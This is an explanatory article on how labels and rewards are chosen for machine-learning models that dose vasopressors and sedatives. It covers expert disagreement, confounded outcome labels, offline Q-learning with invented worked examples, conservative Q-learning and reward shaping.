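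The assumption that a true class exists is harder to fix, though it is plausible for many diagnoses. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* applies latent class analysis to sepsis, which has no definitive test, and compares the problem to measuring intelligence or fear, which psychologists infer from indirect signs. With sleep apnoea, a sleeper either stops breathing or does not. In *Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar*, a model trained on physicians' inconsistent labels sometimes came closer to the truth than the physicians had.

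A question can have a true answer even when agreement among experts is low. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a study of pathologists classifying breast lesions in which κ was 0.34, slightly lower than in Sylolypavan's own Glasgow cases, and few people would conclude that breast lesions have no correct classification. The reason for the disagreement matters, because better information or more care would bring the pathologists closer together but would not help anaesthetists who already agree on every risk and weigh the risks differently.

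Suppose ten such anaesthetists choose doses for many similar patients. Seven always choose the low dose because they care more about the kidneys, and three always choose the high dose because they care more about blood pressure. The Dawid–Skene model can fit these answers perfectly by taking "low" as the truth for every patient, with seven perfect raters and three who are always wrong. It can fit them just as well by taking "high" as the truth, with three perfect raters and seven who are always wrong. The result therefore depends on the starting guess or on prior assumptions. Pullin and colleagues' software has a default setting that mildly favours raters being right about 60% of the time. With that setting, the model takes the majority's preference as the truth and treats the minority's preference as error.

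*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for handling annotator disagreement, explains that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to ambiguous cases. Pullin and colleagues cautiously describe the goal as estimating the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". The survey also covers a newer method, NUTMEG, which estimates separate answers for demographic groups of annotators. Grouping the ten anaesthetists by their priorities would describe them better than calling three of them wrong, but someone would still have to decide which group's answer a patient gets.

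### The guideline

Guideline panels review the trials and publish their reasons, which gives their advice more authority than a vote among raters. But their advice can serve as a label only where it is specific enough. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign sets a blood pressure target, not a dose, and accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid after the first three hours, so a case at that stage would have two labels or none. Anaesthetists have even less guidance. Adiyeke and colleagues note that there are few consensus guidelines on predicting and treating low blood pressure during surgery.

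Hospitals sometimes fill these gaps with their own rules. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests adding vasopressin when norepinephrine alone does not raise the pressure enough, but does not specify at what norepinephrine dose. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied a hospital that had set this threshold at 0.25 µg/kg/min. Of 155 patients with septic shock in 2023, staff treated 98 (63.2%) according to the protocol. They gave vasopressin earlier than the protocol called for to 19 others and withheld it from 38 who had reached the threshold.

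This protocol would take one line of code, so reproducing it doesn't require machine learning. A model trained on it would contradict what staff did for more than a third of the patients, and the label doesn't show whether the staff were careless or had good reasons to depart from the protocol.

In hospital, 30.6% of patients treated according to the protocol died, compared with 52.6% of the others, and the association remained after adjustment for measured differences, including severity of illness. But doctors may depart from a protocol because a patient is unusual or already dying, and de Nadal warns that the study cannot rule out this kind of bias or establish cause. The study also did not compare different thresholds, so even if following the protocol did save lives, a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3 might have worked just as well.

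### The patient's outcome

Outcome labels such as death or AKI avoid most of the disagreement among experts, because death is a matter of fact and AKI nearly is once researchers have fixed its definition. But choosing a dose means comparing outcomes under different doses, and the label records only the outcome under the dose the patient received.

Y(low) is a patient's outcome on the low dose, and Y(high) is their outcome on the high dose. If a patient received the high dose, their Y(high) is recorded, but nobody observes their Y(low), which is called the counterfactual. A model can estimate it only from patients who received the low dose, and they may have received it because they were different to begin with.

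These invented records of 200 patients show how that can mislead:

| Patients | Dose | Number treated | Number with AKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | Low | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Less ill | High | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Very ill | Low | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Very ill | High | 80 | 32 (40%) |

If patients within each row group are otherwise alike, the high dose is better for the kidneys in both groups. But without information on how ill the patients were, a model would learn a risk of 33% for the high dose (33 of 100 patients) and 18% for the low dose (18 of 100), because doctors mostly gave the high dose to the very ill. The model can compare equally ill patients if the records include severity, but not if doctors judged severity partly from things they never wrote down. The 50 sets of notes that Zhang and colleagues read suggest that doctors leave a lot unwritten.

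Training only on patients who did well, with their doses as labels, mostly preserves what doctors were already doing, because the most common treatment supplies most of the good outcomes simply by being common. In the table, 91 of the less ill patients avoided AKI, 72 on the low dose and 19 on the high dose. The "low" share of labels is therefore 79%, compared with 80% before filtering. A model trained on these labels would still recommend the low dose to less ill patients, even though their AKI rate on that dose is twice their rate on the high dose.

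Developers also have to choose which outcome to predict. Predicting only acute kidney injury could lead to a lower recommended dose than predicting only low blood pressure.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its label was the cost of their care. It predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at the score that triggered automatic selection, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

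The reason was that Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so cost understated their need. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients at the same score, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the total cost label and 26.7% with the chronic conditions label. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this difference because it compares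 a model's predictions with the label it was trained on.

The original program made a second substitution, replacing a question about cause and effect with one about prediction. Health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The same assumption would be risky with vasopressors. A patient whose risk of AKI is 60% on either dose gets no kidney benefit from the choice, while a patient whose risk would fall from 20% to 10% benefits a good deal.

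Developers can sometimes detect a biased label with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the cost example with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reports that its method could identify the least biased candidate label. This works because cost and chronic illness are both meant to measure the need for care. Kidney injury and low blood pressure are separate concerns, so finding the less biased measure would not show how to weigh one against the other.

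### The case for using labels anyway

Imitation is reasonably safe where clinicians agree and current practice is good, and Zhang and colleagues built their system around this. For each hour in which a patient's MAP was below 65 mm Hg, they looked for very similar patients and counted the treatments those patients had received. If at least two treatments had each been given to 20 or more of these patients, they classed that hour as a point where clinicians differed. They grouped such points into "decision regions" and got 19 regions from 102,844 time points. The model makes recommendations only in those regions and leaves the rest to usual clinical practice.

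Copying clinicians limits how far the model's advice can depart from normal practice, but agreement among clinicians does not prove them right. If they had all adopted the higher blood pressure target suggested in 2015 for patients with chronic hypertension, their records would show a consensus on that target, even though later trials count against it in older patients. Small errors in imitation can also build up over a long operation. A slightly wrong dose may move the patient into a state that clinicians seldom allow, where the model has few examples to copy.

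When experts disagree, developers can use the distribution of their choices as the label, such as "50% chose 0.1 and 50% chose 0.3". *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) describes this approach, called label distribution learning, as assuming that the ground truth is itself a distribution.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how much information this preserves. The study used 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained some models on the majority's answer and others on the full spread of answers. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.643 with the full spread and 0.487 with majority labels. Adding the same artificial uncertainty to every majority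 label gave a correlation of at most 0.489, because it doesn't show the model which cases are contentious. The models trained on the full spread were also about as good at predicting the majority's answer (77.8% against 76.9%, a difference that could be chance).

Sentences are much easier to label than patients. Kohli found that models needed roughly 20 to 50 annotators per item to learn which items people disagree on. The number will differ between tasks, but few hospitals could spare 20 consultants to label thousands of cases; Sylolypavan and colleagues had 11 consultants and 60 cases.

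Where such labels are available, Zhang and colleagues suggest alerting clinicians when a patient enters a decision region, so that they can compare their plan with what other clinicians did in the past. A doctor about to give 0.3 µg/kg/min might want to know that half of their colleagues would give 0.1. The percentages don't show whether clinicians differ because of mistakes or different priorities, though some methods try to infer clinicians' goals from their choices.

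The patient still needs one dose. Drawing it at random from the experts' answers could give identical patients different doses, 0.1 or 0.3. Choosing the most common answer would be a majority vote again, and averaging the answers would again give 0.2.

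## How a reward takes the place of a label

A reinforcement learning algorithm works backwards from the scores that developers give to patients' outcomes, and estimates how good each dose was.

### From records to Q-values

Developers first cut each patient's record into time steps. Each step supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For example, a patient with a MAP of 58 mm Hg and no vasopressor (s) receives 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine (a), and four hours later has a MAP of 66 (s′). If the reward depends only on survival, r is 0 at this step and every other step except the last.

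The algorithm pools these steps across patients, which is valid only if the current state and action contain everything in the patient's history that helps to predict the next state. This condition is called the Markov property, and a decision problem that satisfies it is a Markov decision process. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) do not consider the assumption restrictive, because developers can add a summary of the history to the state. Adiyeke and colleagues did this by including the total fluid and vasopressor given so far, but such a summary can contain only what somebody recorded.

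The Q-value of a dose in a given state is the expected return from giving that dose and following the policy afterwards. Under the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here "max" means the highest Q-value among the doses a′ that the clinician could give in the next state. A dose's Q-value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment from then on.

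Because Q appears on both sides, the algorithm has to approach the solution gradually. Q-learning starts with a rough guess at every Q-value. For each recorded step, it uses the current guesses to calculate a target,

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards y. This works with a table of values if there are only a few hundred states. If the state consists of continuous measurements, developers instead fit a regression model to all the targets at once, recalculate the targets with the new model, and fit again. This version is fitted Q-iteration. When the values have settled, the policy is to give the dose with the highest Q-value in the patient's current state.

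### A two-step example

These invented records cover 200 patients with low blood pressure who were alike at the start. Doctors gave half of them a high dose of vasopressor and half a low dose, then chose doses again four hours later.

| First dose | Pressure after four hours | Second dose | Patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Recovered | High | 70 | 56 (80%) |
| High | Still low | High | 30 | 18 (60%) |
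| Low | Recovered | Low | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Low | Still low | High | 50 | 30 (60%) |

The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and it comes only at the end. With γ set to 1, each Q-value is a probability of survival.

The calculation starts with the second dose because the reward follows it directly. For patients whose pressure has recovered, the Q-value is 0.9 for the low dose and 0.8 for the high dose. For patients whose pressure is still low, the high dose has a Q-value of 0.6 (48 survivors out of 80). There are no records of the low dose for this group, so the calculation leaves it out for now.

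The first dose brings no reward of its own, so its value comes entirely from the states it leads to. A patient who recovers is now worth 0.9, the value of the better second dose, and a patient who does not is worth 0.6:

Q(start, high) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

Q(start, low) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

The policy is to start with the high dose, switch to the low dose if the pressure recovers, and otherwise stay on the high dose. Comparing survival by first dose alone would have favoured starting low, by 75% to 74%. Starting high looked worse only because the doctors who started high kept the dose high even after the pressure had recovered.

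None of the 70 patients who recovered on the high dose then switched to the low one. The algorithm has joined the first half of some patients' treatment to the second half of others', which lets it recommend a better treatment than any doctor in the records gave. Joining them this way depends on the Markov property. If a patient who recovered on the high dose still needs it to keep the pressure up, the 90% survival of patients who recovered on the low dose doesn't apply. Adding the current dose to the state would remove this error, but then the records would contain no example of the recommended switch.

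### What people still have to decide

The algorithm learned to choose "high" as the first dose from a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, without a label marking that dose as correct. The reward was the only judgement it was given, and few people would dispute it.

The choice is harder for the earlier patient with three possible doses. The low dose meant five hours of low pressure and a 20% risk of AKI, and the high dose meant no low pressure and a 40% risk. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each hour below 65 mm Hg. If it also subtracts 10 points for an AKI, the high dose scores −4 on average and the low dose −7, so the policy chooses the high dose. If it subtracts 40 points for an AKI, then with the same risks the high dose scores −16 and the low dose −13, so the policy chooses the low dose.

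The anaesthetists therefore still disagree, but now about the weight the reward should give each outcome instead of the dose each patient should get. A few weights replace thousands of labels, and everyone can inspect them. The records also do not have to show good treatment, because a bad outcome gives information about the dose that preceded it. However, a badly chosen weight can distort the recommendation for every patient.

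### Is this still supervised learning?

Each round of fitted Q-iteration is an ordinary supervised regression, so the method may still seem to need labels. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to data from children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The study used standard regression software to fit a separate model for each action. The models first learned to predict the immediate reward, and were then refitted over ten rounds to targets built from the previous round's predictions.

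The objection is correct about how the methods work, and for a decision with only one step it is almost entirely correct. In that case, Q-learning predicts the outcome of each dose and chooses the dose with the best prediction. This is the same as training on outcome labels, and the data lack the same counterfactuals, namely the outcomes of the doses each patient did not receive.

With several steps, the targets for all but the last step depend on the model's own estimates rather than only on observations. In the two-step example, all 70 patients who recovered on the high dose contribute a target of 0.9 for their first dose, including the 14 who went on to die. The 0.9 is the model's estimate of how such patients would do on the best second dose, and any error in it becomes part of the next round's targets. A small loss in Q-learning therefore means that the Q-values are consistent with the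 rewards and with each other. They can still be wrong, because the loss doesn't compare them with answers from outside the model, as it would in supervised learning.

Labels are also a special case of rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that anyone who already knows the desired action in every state can set the reward to +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Labels and rewards differ mainly in what people have to supply, and much less in the arithmetic. Developers who have correct doses could use them in reinforcement learning, but developers who can only score outcomes have no dose labels to give a supervised model.

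### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described the AI Clinician, a system for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues credit it with establishing a widely used template for this kind of work.

Komorowski and colleagues took 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of these admissions to build models and the rest to choose one, which they then tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units.

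They described each patient by 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and treatment so far, in four-hour steps covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 750 states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. For both treatments, the lowest level was no treatment, and the other four each covered a quarter of the recorded doses. One vasopressor level ran from 0.08 to 0.22 µg/kg/min, so the model could not distinguish a dose of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

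The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards, and the discount factor was 0.99. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to critics, explains that the reward left out blood pressure because trials had shown that treatments which improve such short-term measures can worsen survival. Rewarding only survival avoids that problem, but it settles the conflict between goals by leaving most of them out, so a survivor who needs dialysis for life gets the same +100 as one who recovers completely.

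With so few states, the researchers could solve the Bellman equation without Q-learning. They counted how often each action led from one state to another and turned the counts into probabilities. Then they used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy, calculates its values, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until nothing changes. They built 500 models from different groupings of the patients and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of performance.

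On average, the resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have raised vasopressor use in the test data from 17% to 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the recommendations, although critics dispute what can be concluded from that comparison. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

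The training data were thin for a model with 18,750 state-action pairs. The 13,666 patients had about 14 steps each, which averages to roughly ten steps per pair, with far more for common treatments and fewer for the rest.

### Reasons that the records leave out

Q-values are only as good as the comparison between patients who received different doses. In the earlier example with less ill and very ill patients, the high dose looked worse for the kidneys only because doctors mostly gave it to the very ill. If the state does not include severity, Q-learning will recommend the low dose for everyone. More records of the same kind would make the estimates less uncertain but would not remove this bias.

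When doctors judge that further treatment is futile, they stop the vasopressor and the patient dies. An algorithm would count those deaths against stopping the drug, although the doctors stopped it because the patients were dying. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients who had received a vasopressor, were off it when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. They warned that including patients whose treatment had been withdrawn would have led to "spurious actions" in the policy. They could write the exclusion rule because withdrawal leaves a recognisable pattern in the records, but when a doctor gives more drug because a patient's skin looks mottled, the records may not show the reason. Sorting patients into 750 groups also hides some of the recorded differences, since patients in the same group can still differ in how ill they are.

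Riachi and colleagues describe a related problem in a sepsis model by Raghu and colleagues, whose reward deducted points for high SOFA scores. The model recommended less aggressive treatment for severely ill patients. Critics attributed this to the data, in which severely ill patients had received aggressive treatment and still had high SOFA scores, so the treatment was associated with low rewards. The records contained no untreated patients for comparison, who might have fared worse.

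### Doses that clinicians rarely gave

In the two-step example, no patient whose pressure was still low received the low dose, so a regression model would have to estimate that dose's value from other patients. Suppose the estimate is 0.95. The Bellman equation takes the highest value in each state, so 0.95 replaces 0.6 in the calculation for the first dose. Starting high is now worth 0.915 and starting low 0.925, so this one bad estimate has reversed the recommendation for the first dose, which 200 patients tried.

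Overestimation is systematic because taking the maximum of the estimated action values selects guesses that are too high and ignores those that are too low. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) explains that an offline algorithm cannot try the overrated action and correct its value, so the error persists and spreads to earlier steps.

Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowers the values of doses that the data do not support. A common version adds this penalty to the regression loss at each recorded step:

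α × [ln(e^Q(s, a₁) + e^Q(s, a₂) + …) − Q(s, recorded dose)]

The sum covers every available dose, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the recorded dose for patients with persistently low pressure is always the high dose, which has a value of 0.6. If the untried low dose has a value of 0.95, the bracket is 0.88. If that value is 0.3, the bracket is 0.55. Training therefore lowers the untried dose's value to reduce the penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the ordinary regression targets hold the values in place for doses that clinicians often gave.

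If we turn Q-values into probabilities by dividing each e^Q by the sum of all the e^Q values, the bracket equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded dose. This is the loss from the tumour example, with the clinician's dose as the label. At α = 0 the method is plain Q-learning, and as α grows it approaches a classifier that imitates clinicians. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers often fix α between 1 and 10 or let the algorithm adjust it. The same α has a weaker effect when the rewards are ±100 than when they are ±1, because the regression errors grow with the square of the reward scale.

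Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough α makes the method's estimate of its policy's value very unlikely to exceed the true value, and that the required α shrinks as the data grow. The proof takes the states as given, so it doesn't cover errors that arise when the records leave out reasons for treatment.

Other methods bring the clinicians' choices back more openly:

- Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues let their algorithm choose freely only among actions with enough records in similar states, with minimums of 5, 10 and 15. Elsewhere it kept to the clinicians' own frequencies. In data from 78 children, this policy disagreed with clinicians 71% less than plain fitted Q-iteration did, and its estimated value was 1.28 units higher than that of pure imitation.
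- *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes two policies trained with an added imitation term, both of which stayed close to clinicians' doses on average.
- In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), the learning method relies on a classifier trained with the clinicians' recorded treatments as labels.

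Wanjari found that implicit Q-learning, a popular method, "collapses" into imitation on sepsis records, where it matched the clinicians' choice 68.7% of the time. A version that deducted reward for unfamiliar combinations of state and dose matched their choice 64.2% of the time, a modest difference. With that deduction, the reward no longer measures only how well the patient did.

As a simpler safeguard, the AI Clinician ignored transitions seen fewer than five times. In 237 of its 750 states, nearly a third, clinicians had taken the recommended action no more than 5% of the time.

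The method in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) comes closest to imitation. It uses a decision tree to find the most common treatments for each kind of patient, and can then choose the one with the best average outcome. The paper estimates that such policies would do better than current practice in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, while its estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning are too variable to be of much use.

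All these offline reinforcement learning methods can improve on clinicians only where clinicians differ, even though such disagreement makes their decisions less reliable as labels. If every doctor gives the same dose in some state, the data contain no other dose to compare it with, and the policy has to copy them. If doctors give different doses, the comparison is fair only when their reasons are unrelated to how the patient would have fared anyway. The ideal data would come from doctors who treat similar patients differently out of habit.

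### Can one number express every goal?

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that a single number can express how good each result is. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a general version, called the reward hypothesis, in which everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of one numerical reward.

The main argument in its favour comes from decision theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a reward of this kind can represent a person's preferences exactly when they meet five conditions. In clinical terms, these are roughly:

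- **Completeness:** for any two courses of illness, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives if both come with the same added chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
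- **Consistency over time:** putting the same first step before two courses changes the strength of the preference between them only by that step's discount factor.

Most of these five conditions look like minimum standards for sensible choice. A doctor has to give some dose, and a doctor whose choices meet all five conditions already acts as if maximizing a number. On this view, writing the number down only makes visible a trade-off the doctor is already making.

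Critics reply that reasonable goals can break the conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness, since some values may not be comparable. A patient may be unable to say whether a longer life on dialysis is better than a shorter one without it, yet not find them equally good. Continuity fails for rankings with an absolute priority, such as the one in the septic shock trial, which put death first and time on organ support second. Under that ranking, no reduction in time on a ventilator could justify even a tiny extra risk of death. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that a single number cannot represent such an ordering. Bowling and colleagues themselves show that a limit on an average, such as "no more than 30% of patients may have AKI", can violate independence.

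Vamplew and colleagues also object that weighted sums can miss good compromises. In the example of the patient with three possible doses, the middle dose meant three hours of low pressure and a 30% risk of AKI. If an AKI is weighted 25 times as heavily as an hour of low pressure, the high and low doses both score −10 and the middle dose scores −10.5. At any other weight, either the high or the low dose beats the middle dose by a larger margin. No weighting selects the middle dose, although an anaesthetist who accepts at most three hours below 65 would choose it. A reward expressed as a single number could still favour the middle dose, for example through a heavy penalty after the third hour, if the state kept count of the hours. The objection therefore applies more to weighted sums than to single numbers in general.

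The objection that some values cannot be compared is weaker for dosing, because the patient will receive some dose whether or not anyone can rank the outcomes. But the theorem of Bowling and colleagues applies to one set of preferences at a time. Two anaesthetists can both meet all five conditions even if one considers a kidney injury as bad as 10 hours of low blood pressure and the other considers it as bad as 40. Each then has a valid reward, and the theorem provides no way to choose between them.

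## How clinical reward functions are built

Most clinical reward functions combine a few standard parts: points for the patient's final outcome, points for changes in measurements along the way, points for keeping a measurement in a target range, and deductions for treatment. Developers have to decide how many points each part carries and when to add or deduct them.

### Points for the final outcome

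The simplest reward is given only at the end of the patient's course. The AI Clinician used +100 for survival and −100 for death. An earlier paper from Zhang and colleagues' group, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), included a version with 1 for survival and 0 for death. With no other rewards and no discounting, the two scales are interchangeable, because maximizing either one maximizes the chance of survival.

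With discounting, the two scales differ. At γ = 0.99, a death at the eighteenth step subtracts 84 points instead of 100, so the ±100 reward gives some credit for postponing a death that happens anyway. On the other scale, a death scores 0 whenever it occurs, so postponing it gets no credit. Whether a few more days of life in intensive care are worth something is an ethical question, and a developer can answer it unintentionally by choosing a scale.

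Developers also choose when to check the outcome. Komorowski and colleagues checked it after 90 days. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), who developed *medR*, a method for designing clinical rewards, based their comparison rewards on survival to discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy should be judged only on what it can control, and that penalizing it for a death 60 days after discharge could train it to avoid stabilizing and discharging patients. The drawback is that a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies on the ward two days later counts as a success.

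A single reward at the end also gives little information about which of a patient's doses mattered. Robust patients can survive poor treatment, and very ill patients can die despite good treatment. Xu and colleagues warn that an algorithm may then attribute the outcome to doses that made no difference, which they call "superstitious learning". This noise averages out with enough comparable patients, but the AI Clinician had only about ten recorded steps for each combination of state and action, which is far too few. Many developers therefore add rewards at intermediate steps.

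### Points along the way

A well-known example comes from the sepsis research of Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, who published *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017). It scores each step by the change in the SOFA score and in blood lactate:

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the dash marks the value at the next step. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate adds or subtracts at most 2 points. At the end, survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15.

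If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 and lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L, the SOFA change earns 0.25 points and the lactate change 1.52. A fall of 1 mmol/L in lactate is therefore worth about 12 SOFA points, or half the scale. Going from the worst SOFA score to the best earns 3 points in total, while surviving instead of dying is worth 30. These weights treat the full recovery of six failing organ systems as equal to a 10-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival. I doubt that many clinicians would choose that number if asked directly. Xu and colleagues describe the choice of measurements and weights in such rewards as "largely ad-hoc", and add that the final outcome often overwhelms the intermediate points.

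The tanh function keeps one extreme blood test from dominating the score, but as a side effect it rewards slow improvement more than fast improvement. A fall in lactate from 8 to 2 scores 4.0 points if it happens in two steps of 3, and 11.1 if it happens in twelve steps of 0.5.

Rewards for other conditions use different measurements. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score for sepsis and mean arterial pressure (MAP) for low blood pressure. For dialysis dosing, one of the rewards Xu and colleagues used for comparison scores each step by the estimated rate at which the kidneys filter blood.

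### When extra points leave the best policy unchanged

Adding intermediate points to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The risk is that the algorithm ends up pursuing the extra points at the expense of the outcome. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of shaping avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, a number that says how promising each state is, and adds to every step

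F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy with these extra points is the same as without them. To see why, add up the discounted extra points over a course that runs from state s₀ to state s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If developers set the potential to 0 when the course ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which no treatment can change because it depends only on the patient's starting state. By the same argument, shaping lowers the Q-value of every dose in any later state s by Φ(s), so the dose with the highest Q-value stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra term that cannot be written in this form changes the best policy in some decision problem.

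The SOFA-change term nearly meets the condition. With a potential of −0.125 × SOFA and no discounting, F is −0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA). With γ at 0.99, the term in the sepsis reward differs from F by −0.00125 × SOFA′ per step, a tiny extra deduction for being ill. The discrepancy is bigger at the end of the course, where the theorem requires a potential of 0 but the sepsis reward does not cancel the patient's last SOFA score. Without discounting, the SOFA-change terms add up to 0.125 × (first SOFA − last SOFA), so they act as a small bonus for ending the course with less organ failure.

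The other two terms are more clearly not potential-based. Without discounting, a potential-based term must sum to zero whenever a patient returns to an earlier state. If lactate rises by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, it returns to its starting value, but the lactate term adds 4.1 points. The deduction for an unchanged SOFA score also doesn't sum to zero. It totals 0.25 points over ten steps at a score of 6, and nothing over ten steps alternating between 6 and 7.

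A developer who cares about organ failure as well as survival wants the final SOFA score to affect the policy, so a reward that does not meet the theorem's conditions is not necessarily a mistake. Xu and colleagues point out that leaving the best policy unchanged is useful only if the original reward already describes ideal care.

Their own reward does not include survival. They had large language models select the important measurements, checked the selection with clinicians, and then had the models write code for a potential that is higher when those measurements are closer to normal. Older measurements get less weight, and the whole potential shrinks with time. The reward at each step is the change in potential, as in the theorem, minus a penalty for treatment.

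The cancellation above suggests that the shrinking does not force a policy to stabilize patients early, although Xu and colleagues say it does. Only the final potential remains in the sum, so points gained by early improvement are lost again as the potential shrinks. If it shrank to zero, the measurements would contribute the same total under every treatment, and the best policy would be the one with the smallest treatment penalty, which is to give no treatment. With partial shrinking, the measurements still count, but for less than the formula seems to imply.

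### Target ranges

For blood pressure, developers often want to reward a range instead of a change. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to dose the sedative propofol and the opioid fentanyl on the records of 1,757 intensive care patients. Propofol widens blood vessels and can lower blood pressure, so their reward includes a term for keeping MAP between 65 and 85 mm Hg:

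r_MAP = 2 / (1 + e^−(MAP − 65)) − 2 / (1 + e^−(MAP − 85)) − 1

The first fraction rises from 0 to 2 as MAP passes 65, and the second does the same as MAP passes 85.

| MAP (mm Hg) | Points |
|---|---|
| 40 | −1.00 |
| 60 | −0.99 |
| 63 | −0.76 |
| 65 | 0 |
| 67 | 0.76 |
| 75 | 1.00 |
| 85 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.99 |

A rule that gave 1 point inside the range and −1 outside would jump by 2 points at 65 mm Hg, so a measurement error of 1 mm Hg could reverse the score. The smooth version spreads that jump over several mm Hg but is almost flat everywhere else, so it barely distinguishes a MAP of 60 from a MAP of 40, and scores 90 about as badly as 40. It also gives 82 the same score as 68. In a model for older patients with septic shock, scoring those two pressures equally would conflict with OPTPRESS, where more patients died with a target of 80–85.

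Eghbali and colleagues used the same formula for sedation, which nurses and doctors grade from 1 (unarousable) to 7 (dangerously agitated), with a target range of 3 to 4. As printed, the formula gives −0.54 at both 3 and 4 and never exceeds −0.51, although they describe the result as close to 1 inside the range. The values are this low because each curve rises over several units and the target range is only one unit wide.

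If the patient's total deviation from the two ranges has shrunk since the previous hour, the reward is the sum of both terms minus 0.02 times the dose. Otherwise it is 0, which Eghbali and colleagues intend as a penalty. For a patient whose sedation stays at level 3 while MAP rises from 50 to 60, the printed formula gives about −1.5 before subtracting the dose term. If MAP instead falls from 50 to 45, it gives 0. Partial recovery therefore scores worse than deterioration. A patient who stays in both ranges also gets 0.

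The program may have differed from the printed formula, because the reported results look sensible. Mean arterial pressure was in range 82% of the time with the learned policy and 55% of the time with the clinicians. Those figures need some caution, since a neural network predicted how patients would respond to the policy's doses. The discount factor was 0.001, so rewards beyond the next hour had almost no effect on the policy, and every patient in the data had survived.

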